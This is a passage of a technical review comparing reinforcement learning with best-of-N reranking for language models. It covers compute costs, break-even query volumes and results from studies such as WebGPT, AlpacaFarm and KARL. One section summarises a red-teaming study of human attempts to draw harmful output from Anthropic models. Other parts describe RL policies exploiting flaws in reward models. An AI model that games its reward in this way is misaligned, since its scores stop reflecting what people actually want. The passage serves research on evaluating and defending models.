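Of the three conventions, the research convention favors best-of-N the most. RL training improves the answer to every future prompt, whereas the compute used for best-of-N improves only the answers in the test set.

Mixing conventions can make a result look stronger than it is. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* estimates that matching RL would take a million samples per prompt. That is decisive for a deployed product, but under the research convention the comparison depends on the size of the test set. In the worked example, RL's training compute would cover a million samples on only five prompts.

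### A real training bill

Stiennon and colleagues' RL run on a 6.7-billion-parameter model took 320 GPU-days, and they give enough detail to check it against the FLOP approximations. They padded every Reddit post to 512 tokens and limited summaries to 48. The policy, reward model and value model were all the same size, and PPO made four update passes over each batch. Each episode therefore took about 203 trillion FLOP, and the million episodes took about $2 \times 10^{20}$.

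The 320 GPU-days equal 27.6 million GPU-seconds, so each GPU averaged about 7 trillion FLOP per second. The V100, the standard data-centre GPU of the time, has a peak of 125 trillion in half precision. The comparison is a little unfair because Stiennon and colleagues kept the weights in 32-bit precision, which is slower, but most of the hardware's capacity evidently went unused. Estimating the run's GPU time from its FLOP count and the V100's peak speed would give a figure more than ten times too low.

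In FLOP, the RL run breaks even with best-of-16 at about 1.6 million summaries. Most of the compute in best-of-16 goes to the reward model, which processes the same long post 16 times to score 16 short summaries. If it processes the post once and reuses the result, break-even moves to about 7.6 million. In GPU time, the break-even point depends on how efficiently the server runs. If best-of-16 took one extra GPU-second per query, RL would need 27.6 million queries to break even.

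The 320 GPU-days cover one RL run. Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies with different KL penalties to see where overoptimisation began, and ran smaller experiments to set PPO's learning rate. For the reward model, they tried at least seven learning rates and three to ten random seeds, but best-of-N would have needed that work as well.

### What FLOP counts leave out

*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* lists several overheads that its estimates exclude, including communication between chips, updates to the optimiser's internal state, data loading and activation checkpointing (recomputing parts of the forward pass to save memory). It excludes them on the grounds that every method in the comparison has them. That is reasonable for comparing RL algorithms with each other, but best-of-N does no training, so excluding these overheads when comparing it with RL favours RL.

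Generation is also much slower than one would estimate from its FLOP count. The GPU must read all of the model's weights from memory to produce each token. For a 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, an H100 takes about 4 milliseconds to read the 14 gigabytes of weights, but only about 0.014 milliseconds to do the arithmetic at its peak speed. The GPU therefore spends nearly all of its time waiting for memory, and it could do the arithmetic for one token in each of a few hundred answers during the same read.

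On a lightly used server, generating 16 answers in parallel may take little longer than generating one, even though it uses 16 times as many FLOP, because the extra samples run on hardware that would otherwise sit idle. On a busy server, other users' requests fill that spare capacity, so the extra samples displace paying work and the FLOP count is a better guide.

The same bottleneck slows RL, which has to generate new answers throughout training. In the worked example, generation accounts for only 11% of RL's FLOP, but *HeaPA* (2026) describes generation as typically dominating RL on checkable problems. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) reports a training step of about 413 seconds, of which sampling answers took about 300, judging them 85 and the update about 10. This split is unusually lopsided because the update changed only a small model, while a large, frozen one wrote the answers.

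Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner comparison in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a teacher in two ways on the same machine. Training on the model's own fresh samples took 148 hours and $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, while training on answers from an existing dataset took 57 hours and $2.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. The first method, which had to generate text, took about 3.2 times as long per FLOP. It isn't RL, but it has the same cycle of sampling and updating.

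Both methods appear to use more compute when it is measured in hours rather than FLOP, and it isn't obvious which is affected more. RL can generate samples in very large batches with no user waiting for them, while the batch sizes available to best-of-N depend on how many requests arrive.

Users also care about latency, the time they wait for an answer. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, give three reasons why it grows with $N$ even when the samples run in parallel:

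- If the server has no room for all $N$ answers at once, some have to queue.
- The batch isn't complete until its longest answer is.
- Each extra answer slightly slows every decoding step.

With best-of-N, the user can't see any text until the reward model has compared the finished answers, whereas an RL-trained policy can stream its answer as it generates it. For a chat product, this delay may matter more than the compute.

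### Drawing fewer or shorter samples

The usual cost of best-of-N assumes that every answer runs to the end and that every prompt gets the same number. Neither is necessary.

*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that abandons weak answers before they are finished. It starts far more answers than the GPU has the memory to finish, sometimes thousands. The stored intermediate results grow with every token, and when they have nearly filled the memory, the reward model scores the unfinished answers. The method drops the lowest-scoring share (half, in the main quality tests) and continues with the rest, repeating this whenever memory runs short.

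Dropping low-scoring answers early works to the extent that an answer's score partway through predicts its final score. For one prompt, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers and scored each after 256 tokens. Dropping every answer that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. This is the ideal saving for that prompt, and it isn't achievable in practice because nobody knows the eventual winner's score in advance.

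In tests by Sun and colleagues, the method used one GPU to reach rewards for which best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs at similar latency. One GPU could hold 120 samples, so best-of-N needed roughly 1,900 to 3,800 samples to match the method. The 16- to 32-fold difference probably overstates the saving in FLOP, because part of the gain comes from filling memory that best-of-N leaves empty early in generation, and because Sun and colleagues ran the baseline on a standard library function but wrote their own efficient code for the new method.

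The baseline may also not have been worth matching. GPT-4-Turbo compared each method's answers with those of best-of-120. For Llama-3-8B, best-of-480 won 58.9% of these comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 59.2%, so the last eightfold increase in samples barely raised the win rate. Early rejection won 73.6% with Llama-3-8B, but with Mistral-7B it won 69.4%, compared with 76.1% for best-of-3,840.

The savings are smaller when $N$ is modest and the reward model is large. In the worked example, suppose the developer starts 16 answers, scores them after 100 tokens and finishes only the best four. This halves the number of generated tokens. But the reward model makes 20 passes instead of 16, though most are shorter, and total compute per query falls by only 28%. Break-even with RL rises from 360,000 queries to about 510,000.

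The method can also lower quality, because reward models are trained on complete answers and may score partial ones inaccurately. It also discards any answer that begins badly and ends well. Sun and colleagues suggest training reward models to predict the final score from an unfinished answer. They also found less benefit with a model that writes short answers, since these leave fewer chances to reject anything.

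Another saving comes from stopping as soon as an answer is good enough. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) notes that some prompts yield a strong answer within a few samples while others need many. The threshold rule discussed earlier with quantilizers, which accepts the first answer in the top fraction $w$, shows how much this could save. Its win rate of $1 - w/2$ matches best-of-N's when $w = 2/(N+1)$, and it then takes $(N+1)/2$ draws on average. Matching best-of-16's win rate therefore takes an average of 8.5 draws instead of 16, which moves the break-even point with RL to about 690,000 queries.

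This assumes that the developer knows how each score ranks among the base policy's answers to that prompt, but in practice the developer has to estimate it. Drawing answers one at a time also rules out parallel sampling, so the average user would wait 8.5 times as long as for a single answer. Jacobson and colleagues compromise by drawing at most two batches, the second only if the best score in the first is below a threshold. They lower the threshold when the first batch was slow, since the second will probably be slow too. In simulations, their method reached the same reward as best-of-N with less sampling and waiting time combined.

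### Exchange rates between training and inference

*Trading off compute in training and inference*, published by Epoch AI in July 2023, was an early attempt to estimate how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute. Epoch AI estimated that using 10 to 100 times more compute per query could typically cut training compute by a factor of about 10 without reducing performance. Where answers are easy to check, as in programming and formal proofs, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute might cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Epoch AI had little confidence in this second estimate, which came from extending a fitted curve over twice the range of its data. If a system could submit only ten of its programs for checking, the reduction in training compute stopped at a factor of about 10, with 28 times more inference compute.

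Later data roughly agree with the basic rate. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared recent models on several benchmarks and concluded that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 25 times as much inference compute. For example, to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many tokens, so 25 looks somewhat high. In every period studied, gains flattened beyond a certain number of tokens.

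Both estimates are mostly about pretraining, so they don't settle how RL compares with best-of-N. Ord's estimate is more relevant because it compares inference with RL. Using OpenAI's published charts for its o1 reasoning model, Ord found that 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On that trend, RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference.

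Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this evidence is thin, because the charts had few points and no numbers on the compute axis. Better RL algorithms can also more than double the slope. It also notes that Ord's inference figures come mostly from longer reasoning and leave out methods such as best-of-N, so the returns to inference could be higher.

If Ord's rate is right, a tenfold increase in RL is worth about a 3.2-fold increase in inference, but which is cheaper depends on how many queries the model serves. The extra RL costs nine times the original RL bill, and the extra inference costs 2.2 times the original inference bill. More RL is therefore cheaper once total spending on inference exceeds about four times the RL bill, which happens at around 37 million queries in the worked example. Companies with large products easily pass that point, and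 Ord accepts that RL was a good deal for them while it was a small part of the total training cost.

Falling prices make RL less worthwhile, because a developer pays for training at today's prices and for later queries at lower ones. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. If prices fall fivefold a year and the number of queries stays steady, all future queries together cost no more than about seven and a half months of queries at today's price. An RL run that would need longer than that to recover its cost at today's price therefore never recovers it. In practice the effect is weaker, because part of the fall comes from newer and smaller models, and a developer who switches to one of those has to pay for RL again.

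## Head-to-head tests on preference and harmlessness

Several groups have compared RL and best-of-N on open-ended answers judged by people or a stronger model. Most started both methods from the same base policy, and many used the same reward model for both, but few matched compute. The tests from 2021 to 2023 used models that are weak by current standards, so their exact percentages may not carry over to newer ones.

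### WebGPT

WebGPT answered questions from a Reddit forum called Explain Like I'm Five by searching the web, quoting pages and writing an answer with references. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 human demonstrations of the task and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and trained the reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. Labellers checked each claim against the quoted references, which took about ten minutes per comparison. The labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

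All models in the main comparison had 175 billion parameters. Best-of-64 was preferred to the plain imitation model 68% of the time, and RL was preferred to the same model 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues report no direct comparison between best-of-64 and RL, but under the Bradley-Terry model these rates imply that best-of-64 would be preferred about 61% of the time.

RL and best-of-64 started from the same imitation model and used the same reward model, but differed in inference compute and KL divergence. Nakano and colleagues stopped RL at about 12 nats from the imitation model, summed over a whole browsing session. Best-of-64 gained more at a divergence of at most 3.17 nats, about a quarter as much.

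Besides the extra attempts and the reward model's training data, Nakano and colleagues give two more reasons why best-of-N did better than RL. The web is unpredictable, and best-of-N lets the model visit many sites and judge afterwards which were useful. Best-of-N also needs no hyperparameter tuning, unlike RL.

The benefit of visiting more sites would disappear in a task without browsing. Some evidence suggests that RL exploited the reward model, because a second reward model, trained on separate data, predicted human preferences well except when RL had optimised the policy. RL may also have been poorly tuned. Human evaluations were noisy and expensive, so Nakano and colleagues used them sparingly, and they compared only a couple of KL budgets for the largest model.

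The imitation model needed careful tuning as well. Its reward model score usually kept rising after its validation loss had reached its lowest point, so stopping training at that point would give a weaker baseline and credit RL with gains that more imitation training could have supplied. The 58% figure was measured after the tuning that, as noted earlier, closed much of the original gap.

### Is 64 samples against one a fair contest?

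The comparison is not a fair test of which method makes better use of inference compute. A rough calculation suggests how many samples best-of-N would need to match RL. The log-odds of RL's 58% preference rate are 43% of those of best-of-64's 68%. If rewards are normally distributed and the log-odds rise in proportion to the reward, RL's gain is about 43% of best-of-64's gain of 2.34 standard deviations, or about one standard deviation. The best of four samples gains about that much. So RL would probably beat best-of-N with one to three samples per question and lose to it with more than four.

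The result changes when total compute is counted. The RL run lasted 18 PPO iterations of 65,536 model actions each, or about 1.2 million actions in total, where an action is a step such as a search, a click or a piece of an answer. If each attempt at a question takes 50 actions, and training on an action takes eight times as many FLOP as generating it, RL uses less total compute than best-of-64 after about 3,000 questions, a number a popular product would reach almost immediately.

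Nakano and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed inference budget between a larger model and more samples. They varied the size of the policy and reward model together and scored the answers with a separate 175B reward model. Some reranking was generally worthwhile at every budget, but too much wasted compute. They chose three efficient combinations for their main evaluations: a 760M model with best-of-4, a 13B model with best-of-16 and a 175B model with best-of-64. From the smallest combination to the largest, model size rises 230-fold but the number of samples rises only 16-fold.

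Generating one answer with the 175B model takes about as much compute as generating 13 with the 13B model. At equal inference compute, the best of those 13 answers may therefore be a fairer baseline for RL than one sample from the 175B imitation model. Nakano and colleagues didn't test the RL-trained model against that baseline.

### AlpacaFarm

People preferred RL in the next large test. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on 10,000 demonstrations. They trained a reward model on 10,000 human comparisons and optimised against it with PPO and best-of-N. Crowdworkers compared each method's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

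| Method | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 55.1% |
| Best-of-N | 50.7% |
| Fine-tuned base policy | 44.3% |

Best-of-N achieved 59% of PPO's improvement over the base policy with no training beyond the reward model. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the errors are independent, PPO's lead of 4.4 points is about 1.8 standard errors of the difference, so it is likely but not certain to be real.

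The paper labels the method best-of-1024 in its main results, but a later table lists the same result, rounded to 51%, as best-of-16. Best-of-16 is more plausible, because Dubois and colleagues say elsewhere that the best $N$ was about 16.

Longer answers may explain part of PPO's lead, since the annotators preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time. The base policy's answers averaged 278 characters and best-of-16's averaged 565. PPO performed best between 40 and 80 training steps, and its answers averaged 683 characters at step 40 and 624 at step 80.

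The RL run took little compute. PPO sampled 512 answers per step and reached its peak after 20,000 to 41,000 answers, in less than two hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. Drawing best-of-16 answers for 20,000 instructions took about four hours, so PPO's training took no more machine time than best-of-16 on about 10,000 prompts. This comparison excludes the runs needed to tune the KL penalty and find the stopping point, but even ten times the training time would be modest for a widely used model.

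The ranking of the two methods also depended on the quality of the preference labels. Dubois and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated annotators. When the labels came from a single GPT-4 prompt, which was much more consistent than human annotators, overoptimisation disappeared and best-of-1024 did much better than PPO. When they used a pool of 13 simulated annotators and flipped 25% of the labels at random, overoptimisation returned and PPO had a small lead, 46.8% to 45.0%. A reward model trained on noisy labels makes more errors that best-of-N can exploit when $N$ is large, so clean synthetic labels can make best-of-N look better than it would with human ones.

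### Controlled Decoding

The tests above didn't match the two methods on KL divergence. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) plotted best-of-N and three training methods (PPO, DPO and IPO) against KL, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the rejected one, without a separate RL loop. IPO is a variant with different regularisation. To make the comparison fairer, Mudgal and colleagues trained DPO and IPO on fresh pairs of answers from the current policy, ranked by the same reward.

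In the cleanest experiment, the reward was response length, so there was no gap between proxy and gold reward to exploit. Best-of-N still produced longer responses than PPO at the same KL, so PPO must have fallen well short of the tilted policy. Best-of-N's true lead may be slightly larger, because Mudgal and colleagues calculated its KL with the usual formula, which can overstate it.

Best-of-N also did best at producing helpful and harmless replies, with a larger PaLM 2 model judging how often each method beat the base policy. It also beat IPO in a summarisation test. Each training method was run several times with different learning rates and penalties, so a single bad setting is unlikely to explain all of these results.

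Equal KL did not mean equal compute. Each trained policy wrote one response, while best-of-N needed up to about 50 in the length experiment, where best-of-50 has a KL of at most 2.93 nats. Mudgal and colleagues reduced this cost by choosing between short blocks of text instead of whole responses. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw $K$ possible continuations of a fixed number of tokens from the base policy.
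2. Estimate the final reward of each with a separately trained scorer.
3. Keep the continuation with the highest estimate and repeat from there until the response is complete.

With $K = 6$, this method gave about the same length and KL as best-of-50, with roughly an eighth of the sampling. It was less successful for helpfulness and harmlessness, where it beat the training methods but did not match best-of-N. A likely reason is that the scorer was less accurate than the full reward model, picking the human-preferred response 63% of the time on test data, compared with 71%. Unlike best-of-N, the method also requires training the scorer.

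Mudgal and colleagues fixed the number of responses generated in parallel in only one experiment. With 4, 8 or 16 parallel samples, choosing between blocks of tokens produced longer responses at a given KL than reranking the same number of complete responses from a DPO-trained model. They did not compare a single PPO response with a best-of-N system that used the same total compute.

### Red-teaming and harmlessness

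Attackers look for the prompts on which a model fails, so average preference is a poor guide to how well a model resists them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 38,961 attempts by people to get harmful output from Anthropic's models. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and came in four types: a plain language model, one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, one with rejection sampling, and one trained with RLHF.

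The rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack at every size. They drew 16 responses and kept the two that a preference model ranked as least harmful. They often resisted attacks by being evasive, which is safe but not very helpful. The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types, including rejection sampling, showed no trend with size.

Rejection sampling and RLHF were tested at the same model sizes against the same kind of attack, but rejection sampling used 16 samples for every reply and RLHF used one. Rejection sampling ranked higher, though RLHF narrowed the gap as models grew. If that trend continued beyond 52 billion parameters, RLHF would eventually match rejection sampling with a fraction of the inference compute, but three model sizes are too few to establish that it would continue.

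An earlier Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reports that RLHF models repeatedly updated with new human feedback seemed to do about as well as best-of-64 or better. The paper calls this a very rough judgement, because the rejection-sampling models came from an earlier stage of the research with different data and settings. It also gives the KL divergence of best-of-64 as $\log 64 \approx 4.2$ nats, about one nat more than the usual formula gives.

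### A test with pairwise preferences in 2026

More recent work tends to present best-of-N and its variants as replacements for training. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one people would prefer. Their Best-of-Nash method draws $N$ responses, compares every pair and finds a probability distribution over them that no response in the sample beats more than half the time.

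In practice, Best-of-Nash is close to ordinary reranking. In a check on samples of 64 responses, one response beat all the others 73.8% of the time, and Best-of-Nash returns that response when it exists. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of general requests, Best-of-Nash scored 68.8%, compared with 67.9% for a simpler rule that picks the response with the highest average win probability.

The most relevant test used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, as the base policy. Hosseini and colleagues either fine-tuned it with Nash-MD, an RL method that learns from a preference model, or left it unchanged and applied Best-of-Nash with 64 samples. Both methods used the same preference model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared the responses with reference answers, and a draw counted as half a win.

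| Method | Wins | Draws | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 13.0% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 34.2% |
| Nash-MD, one sample | 14.0% | 55.0% | 31.0% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-Nash, 64 samples | 29.0% | 43.0% | 28.0% | 50.5% |

Nash-MD mostly turned losses into draws, while Best-of-Nash more than doubled the number of wins. But Hosseini and colleagues used only 100 test prompts per dataset, so each win rate has a standard error of three or four points, and the nine-point lead is uncertain. They trained Nash-MD for one epoch and report its main settings, but not how much compute it used or whether longer training would have helped.

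The gap in inference compute was very large. Comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 runs of a preference model with 8 billion parameters. With 200-token prompts and 300-token answers, as in the earlier worked example, those runs take about 40,000 times as many FLOP as generating one answer with the 0.6-billion-parameter policy. A developer with that much compute could use a much larger model instead. The test therefore compared a small model on its own with the same small model plus a far larger model to evaluate its answers.

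Hosseini and colleagues also report that, with up to 64 samples, their methods match a DPO-trained version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at summarising Reddit posts. Best-of-Nash raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.5%. To avoid giving DPO an unfair advantage, Hosseini and colleagues left out two other datasets that the DPO model had learned from. But this means they tested DPO on a task outside its preference training, so the result doesn't show that reranking would match a model trained for summarisation.

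One study compared ordinary best-of-N only with the base policy and Best-of-Nash. On HelpSteer2, best-of-128 with a standard reward model raised the win rate from 47% to 64%, and Best-of-Nash reached 68%. That test didn't include a trained policy, so it doesn't show how much RL would have raised the win rate.

### A safety test in 2026

RL did better in a test with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, trained a reward model $r$ for helpfulness and a cost model $c$ for harm, then used best-of-20 to pick the response with the highest

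$$r(x, y) - \lambda\, c(x, y)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much helpfulness the developer will give up to reduce harm. Chittepu and colleagues chose the smallest weight that kept the average harm score below a limit. They compared their method mainly with Safe-RLHF, which uses RL to maximise helpfulness under the same kind of limit, and SafeDPO, which trains on preference pairs without an RL loop. All methods started from the same fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

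Safe-RLHF had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness on 1,024 test prompts, whether scored by specialised models or by GPT-4o-mini. The specialised models scored best-of-20 as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, while GPT-4o-mini scored the two about equally.

Best-of-20 also could not reduce harm below a certain level. Lower harm scores are better, and its average was −3.50 with no weight on harm. Meeting a limit of −4 required a weight of about 0.6, and meeting a limit of −4.5 required 17.4, at which the method almost ignores helpfulness. It could not meet a limit of −5. The base policy evidently produced too few very safe responses for best-of-20 to find one for most prompts. Drawing more samples would help, but RL can train the policy to produce such responses often.

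The choice of judge matters here too. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models, so both of its ratings seem to largely reflect general quality. They barely changed when Chittepu and colleagues changed $\lambda$, even though the specialised models' ratings showed a large change in harm. A comparison that relied on GPT-4o-mini alone would therefore provide little information about safety.

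Chittepu and colleagues report training Safe-RLHF on four A100 GPUs and SafeDPO on two, but they give no training times, so the break-even volume is unknown. Best-of-20 also required upfront compute, because choosing $\lambda$ took 40,000 sampled responses. That is about as many as PPO used to reach its peak in AlpacaFarm, but choosing $\lambda$ involved no weight updates.

### The same results with one sample each

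With one sample each, best-of-N is just the base policy. Three of the tests report enough numbers to show how this changes the result.

| Test and measure | As reported | One sample each |
|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues, preference over imitation | Best-of-64 68%, RL 58% | Imitation 50%, RL 58% |
| Dubois and colleagues, win rate against Davinci003 | Best-of-N 50.7%, PPO 55.1% | Base 44.3%, PPO 55.1% |
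| Hosseini and colleagues, win rate on HelpSteer2 | Best-of-Nash 50.5%, Nash-MD 41.5% | Base 34.2%, Nash-MD 41.5% |

If best-of-N is limited to one sample, the WebGPT and Nash results reverse, and PPO's lead in AlpacaFarm more than doubles. In the red-teaming study, rejection sampling would lose its advantage over the prompted model. Safe-RLHF would keep its lead over the reranked Llama model, and SafeDPO would probably pull ahead of that model too. The Controlled Decoding curves would still be correct comparisons at equal KL, but best-of-N would be at the start of its curve, with no KL divergence and no gain.

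A larger inference budget would let best-of-N catch up with RL in some of the comparisons that RL won, but not all. In WebGPT, about four samples are probably enough for best-of-N to catch up. In AlpacaFarm, best-of-N with human labels performed best with about 16 samples and still trailed PPO, so more compute would not have closed the gap without a better reward model.

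## Reranking the outputs of an RL-trained model

Most of the tests so far compared one sample from an RL-trained policy with the best of N from the base policy, which changes both the weights and the number of samples. But a developer can also rerank the RL-trained policy's samples. A two-by-two design tests each policy with one sample and with the best of N.

The most informative comparison is between the RL-trained policy and the base policy at the same N. If the RL-trained policy is better with one sample but not when both are reranked, training mostly produced the improvement that reranking would have provided anyway. If it is still better after reranking, training may have added something that N samples from the base policy can't provide.

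### How much of the lead should survive

Suppose the base policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and RL raises the average by about 1. The table shows RL's remaining lead at equal N, in standard deviations, for three ways RL could have raised the average.

| Effect of RL on the rewards | 1 sample | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher average, same spread | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
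| Exact copy of best-of-4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Higher average, half the spread | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The tilted policy keeps the same spread as the base policy, so its lead stays constant as the number of samples grows. For a policy that copies best-of-4, each sample is the best of four base samples, so its best-of-N always equals the base policy's best-of-4N. Training therefore remains equivalent to drawing four times as many base samples, but the policy's lead halves by 64 samples. If RL halves the spread, the base policy catches up at about 27 samples.

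A more useful measure is therefore the number of base samples needed to match the best of N samples from the RL-trained policy. If that number is about 4N for every N, RL has had roughly the same effect as replacing each sample with the best of four base samples. For the tilted policy, the multiple grows with N, and matching its best-of-64 takes roughly 1,400 base samples. A multiple below one means that reranking N samples works less well after training than before.

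### Why reranking erased RL's lead in WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues tested their model with and without RL, and with and without reranking. RL added little when they also reranked the outputs, so they left it out of their final system.

They suggest two reasons. RL and reranking both optimise against the same reward model, so the RL-trained model's top-scoring answers may be the ones the reward model overrates most. RL also lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its samples are, and if 64 answers are nearly alike, the best is little better than the average.

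Human preferences alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but the reward model's scores could help. If low entropy is the problem, reranking should raise the score less for the RL-trained model than for the imitation model. If the reward model is the problem, the score should rise as usual but human ratings shouldn't.

There is evidence that a loss of variety can make reranking less effective even without a flawed reward model. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO, using the share of tests that a program passed as the reward. On contest problems, the share it solved with one sample rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the share it solved at least once in 128 samples fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Entropy also fell, and some correct programs that the original model occasionally wrote had apparently become too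 rare to appear in 128 samples.

### A lead that survived: KARL

*KARL* (2026) describes a search agent from the software company Databricks, which used RL to train the open model GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions from large document collections. The trained agent scored higher than the original GLM 4.5 Air on all six benchmarks at every N from 5 to 20 attempts per question. At 20 attempts, its lead ranged from 1.9 to 5.9 points.

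The table shows the benchmarks at the two ends of that range. TREC-Biogen involves writing biomedical reports, and FinanceBench involves answering questions about company accounts. The GLM scores at 20 attempts are the KARL scores minus the reported leads.

| Benchmark | Model | 1 attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-Biogen | GLM 4.5 Air | 66.0 | 80.8 |
| TREC-Biogen | KARL | 80.2 | 86.7 |
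| FinanceBench | GLM 4.5 Air | 72.7 | 82.3 |
| FinanceBench | KARL | 76.0 | 84.2 |

Extra attempts closed more than half of RL's lead on the two tasks that KARL was trained on. The lead fell from 14.2 points to 5.9 on TREC-Biogen, and from 13.8 to at most 5.9 on BrowseComp-Plus, where several clues identify one entity. On the other four benchmarks, the lead was small to begin with and mostly held up. FinanceBench has only 150 questions, so its 1.9-point lead is a difference of about three questions, and the consistency across six benchmarks is better evidence than any one gap.

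Equal N didn't favour KARL on compute. It solved tasks in fewer steps than GLM 4.5 Air and cost less per query.

In this test, the model that made the attempts also read all the final answers, could search again, and wrote a combined answer, so it wasn't plain best-of-N. On a benchmark of internal company notes, the combined answer was better than all five attempts 23.7% of the time. KARL's lead could therefore come partly from combining answers better. Another experiment gives a hint of this. GLM 4.5 Air did the searching, but an RL-trained model summarised the search history, which raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 44% to 54%. Using the same model to combine both sets of attempts would show whether KARL's lead comes partly from this skill.

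*KARL* also reports results with perfect selection, where the benchmark's own grading picks the best attempt. One attempt from a version trained only on TREC-Biogen matched the best of 8 from GLM 4.5 Air, and the best of two beat the best of 16. The paper takes this as a sign that RL taught new abilities. But a model that exactly copied best-of-8 sampling from GLM 4.5 Air would also match the best of 16 with two attempts, so only the margin over the best of 16 is evidence of new abilities.

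Results on questions that GLM 4.5 Air had failed 16 times in a row are more suggestive. A version trained on BrowseComp-Plus answered 37% of them at least once in 16 attempts, although it had not been trained on them. The original model could probably have answered some of these with more attempts, because a model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing it 16 times in a row.

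### Why the two results differ

The reward is probably the most important difference. WebGPT used the same learned reward model for training and reranking. KARL's training reward came from checking answers against reference answers, and no reward model chose among its attempts, so the second round of optimisation didn't exploit the same errors as the first.

The tasks also differed in how much training could fix. On BrowseComp-Plus, GLM 4.5 Air often used all 200 of its allowed steps without settling on an answer, and sampling more attempts repeats that behavior. After RL, the agent found 37% more distinct documents on this benchmark over the same number of searches. This increase is within single attempts, so it doesn't show that separate attempts became more varied.

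The training methods differ too. WebGPT used PPO, while KARL fitted the tilted policy more directly. It sampled eight attempts per question from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and adjusted the weights to make these two quantities as close as possible for each attempt:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \quad \text{and} \quad r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

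They are equal for the tilted policy, which preserves the relative probabilities of equally good answers, so a method that gets close to it should lose less variety. KARL then repeated the process with the new policy as the reference. Model size is an unlikely explanation, since WebGPT's 175-billion-parameter model was the larger of the two. But the two differ in so many ways that neither result shows how RL affects reranking in general.

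### Training for the best of N

Nakano and colleagues suggested changing the RL objective to suit reranking. Ordinary RL maximises the average reward of one sample, which favours consistently decent answers. If a model gets several tries at a mathematics problem, for example, training it to explore different strategies may work better than training it to produce its single best attempt each time (*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, 2025).

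The corresponding objective is the expected maximum of N rewards, often called max@k, with k in place of N:

$$J_N(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, \dots, y_N \sim \pi}\Big[\max_i r(x, y_i)\Big]$$

Let $p$ be the policy's probability for a response $y$, and let $P$ be the total probability of lower-scoring responses. By the rule given earlier, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability $(P + p)^N - P^N$. Suppose training raises $p$ slightly and takes that probability from worse responses. The sum $P + p$ stays fixed while $P$ falls, so the chance of returning $y$ rises at a rate of $N P^{N-1}$. When individual responses are very improbable, $P$ is simply the quantile $u$ of $y$, and the gradient is approximately

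$$\nabla J_N \approx \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[N u^{N-1}\, r(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the ordinary RL gradient with each response's term multiplied by $N u^{N-1}$, the same factor by which best-of-N changes the response's probability. At $N = 8$ the factor is only 0.06 for the median response, so the policy can produce many mediocre samples with little penalty, provided that some are excellent.

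*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) uses this weighting. The weighting is an approximation because it ignores how changing one response's probability affects the other responses' chances of winning. In a check at $N = 8$, its estimate of the effect of raising a response's probability was 26% too high on average. The paper recommends a lower learning rate.

Differentiating the expected maximum directly gives the exact weight, $N\,\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\, r(x,y) - M)]$, where $M$ is the highest reward among the other $N - 1$ samples. The weight counts only the amount by which a response's reward exceeds $M$. It grows with that reward at a rate of $N u^{N-1}$, because an increase matters only if all the other samples score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$.

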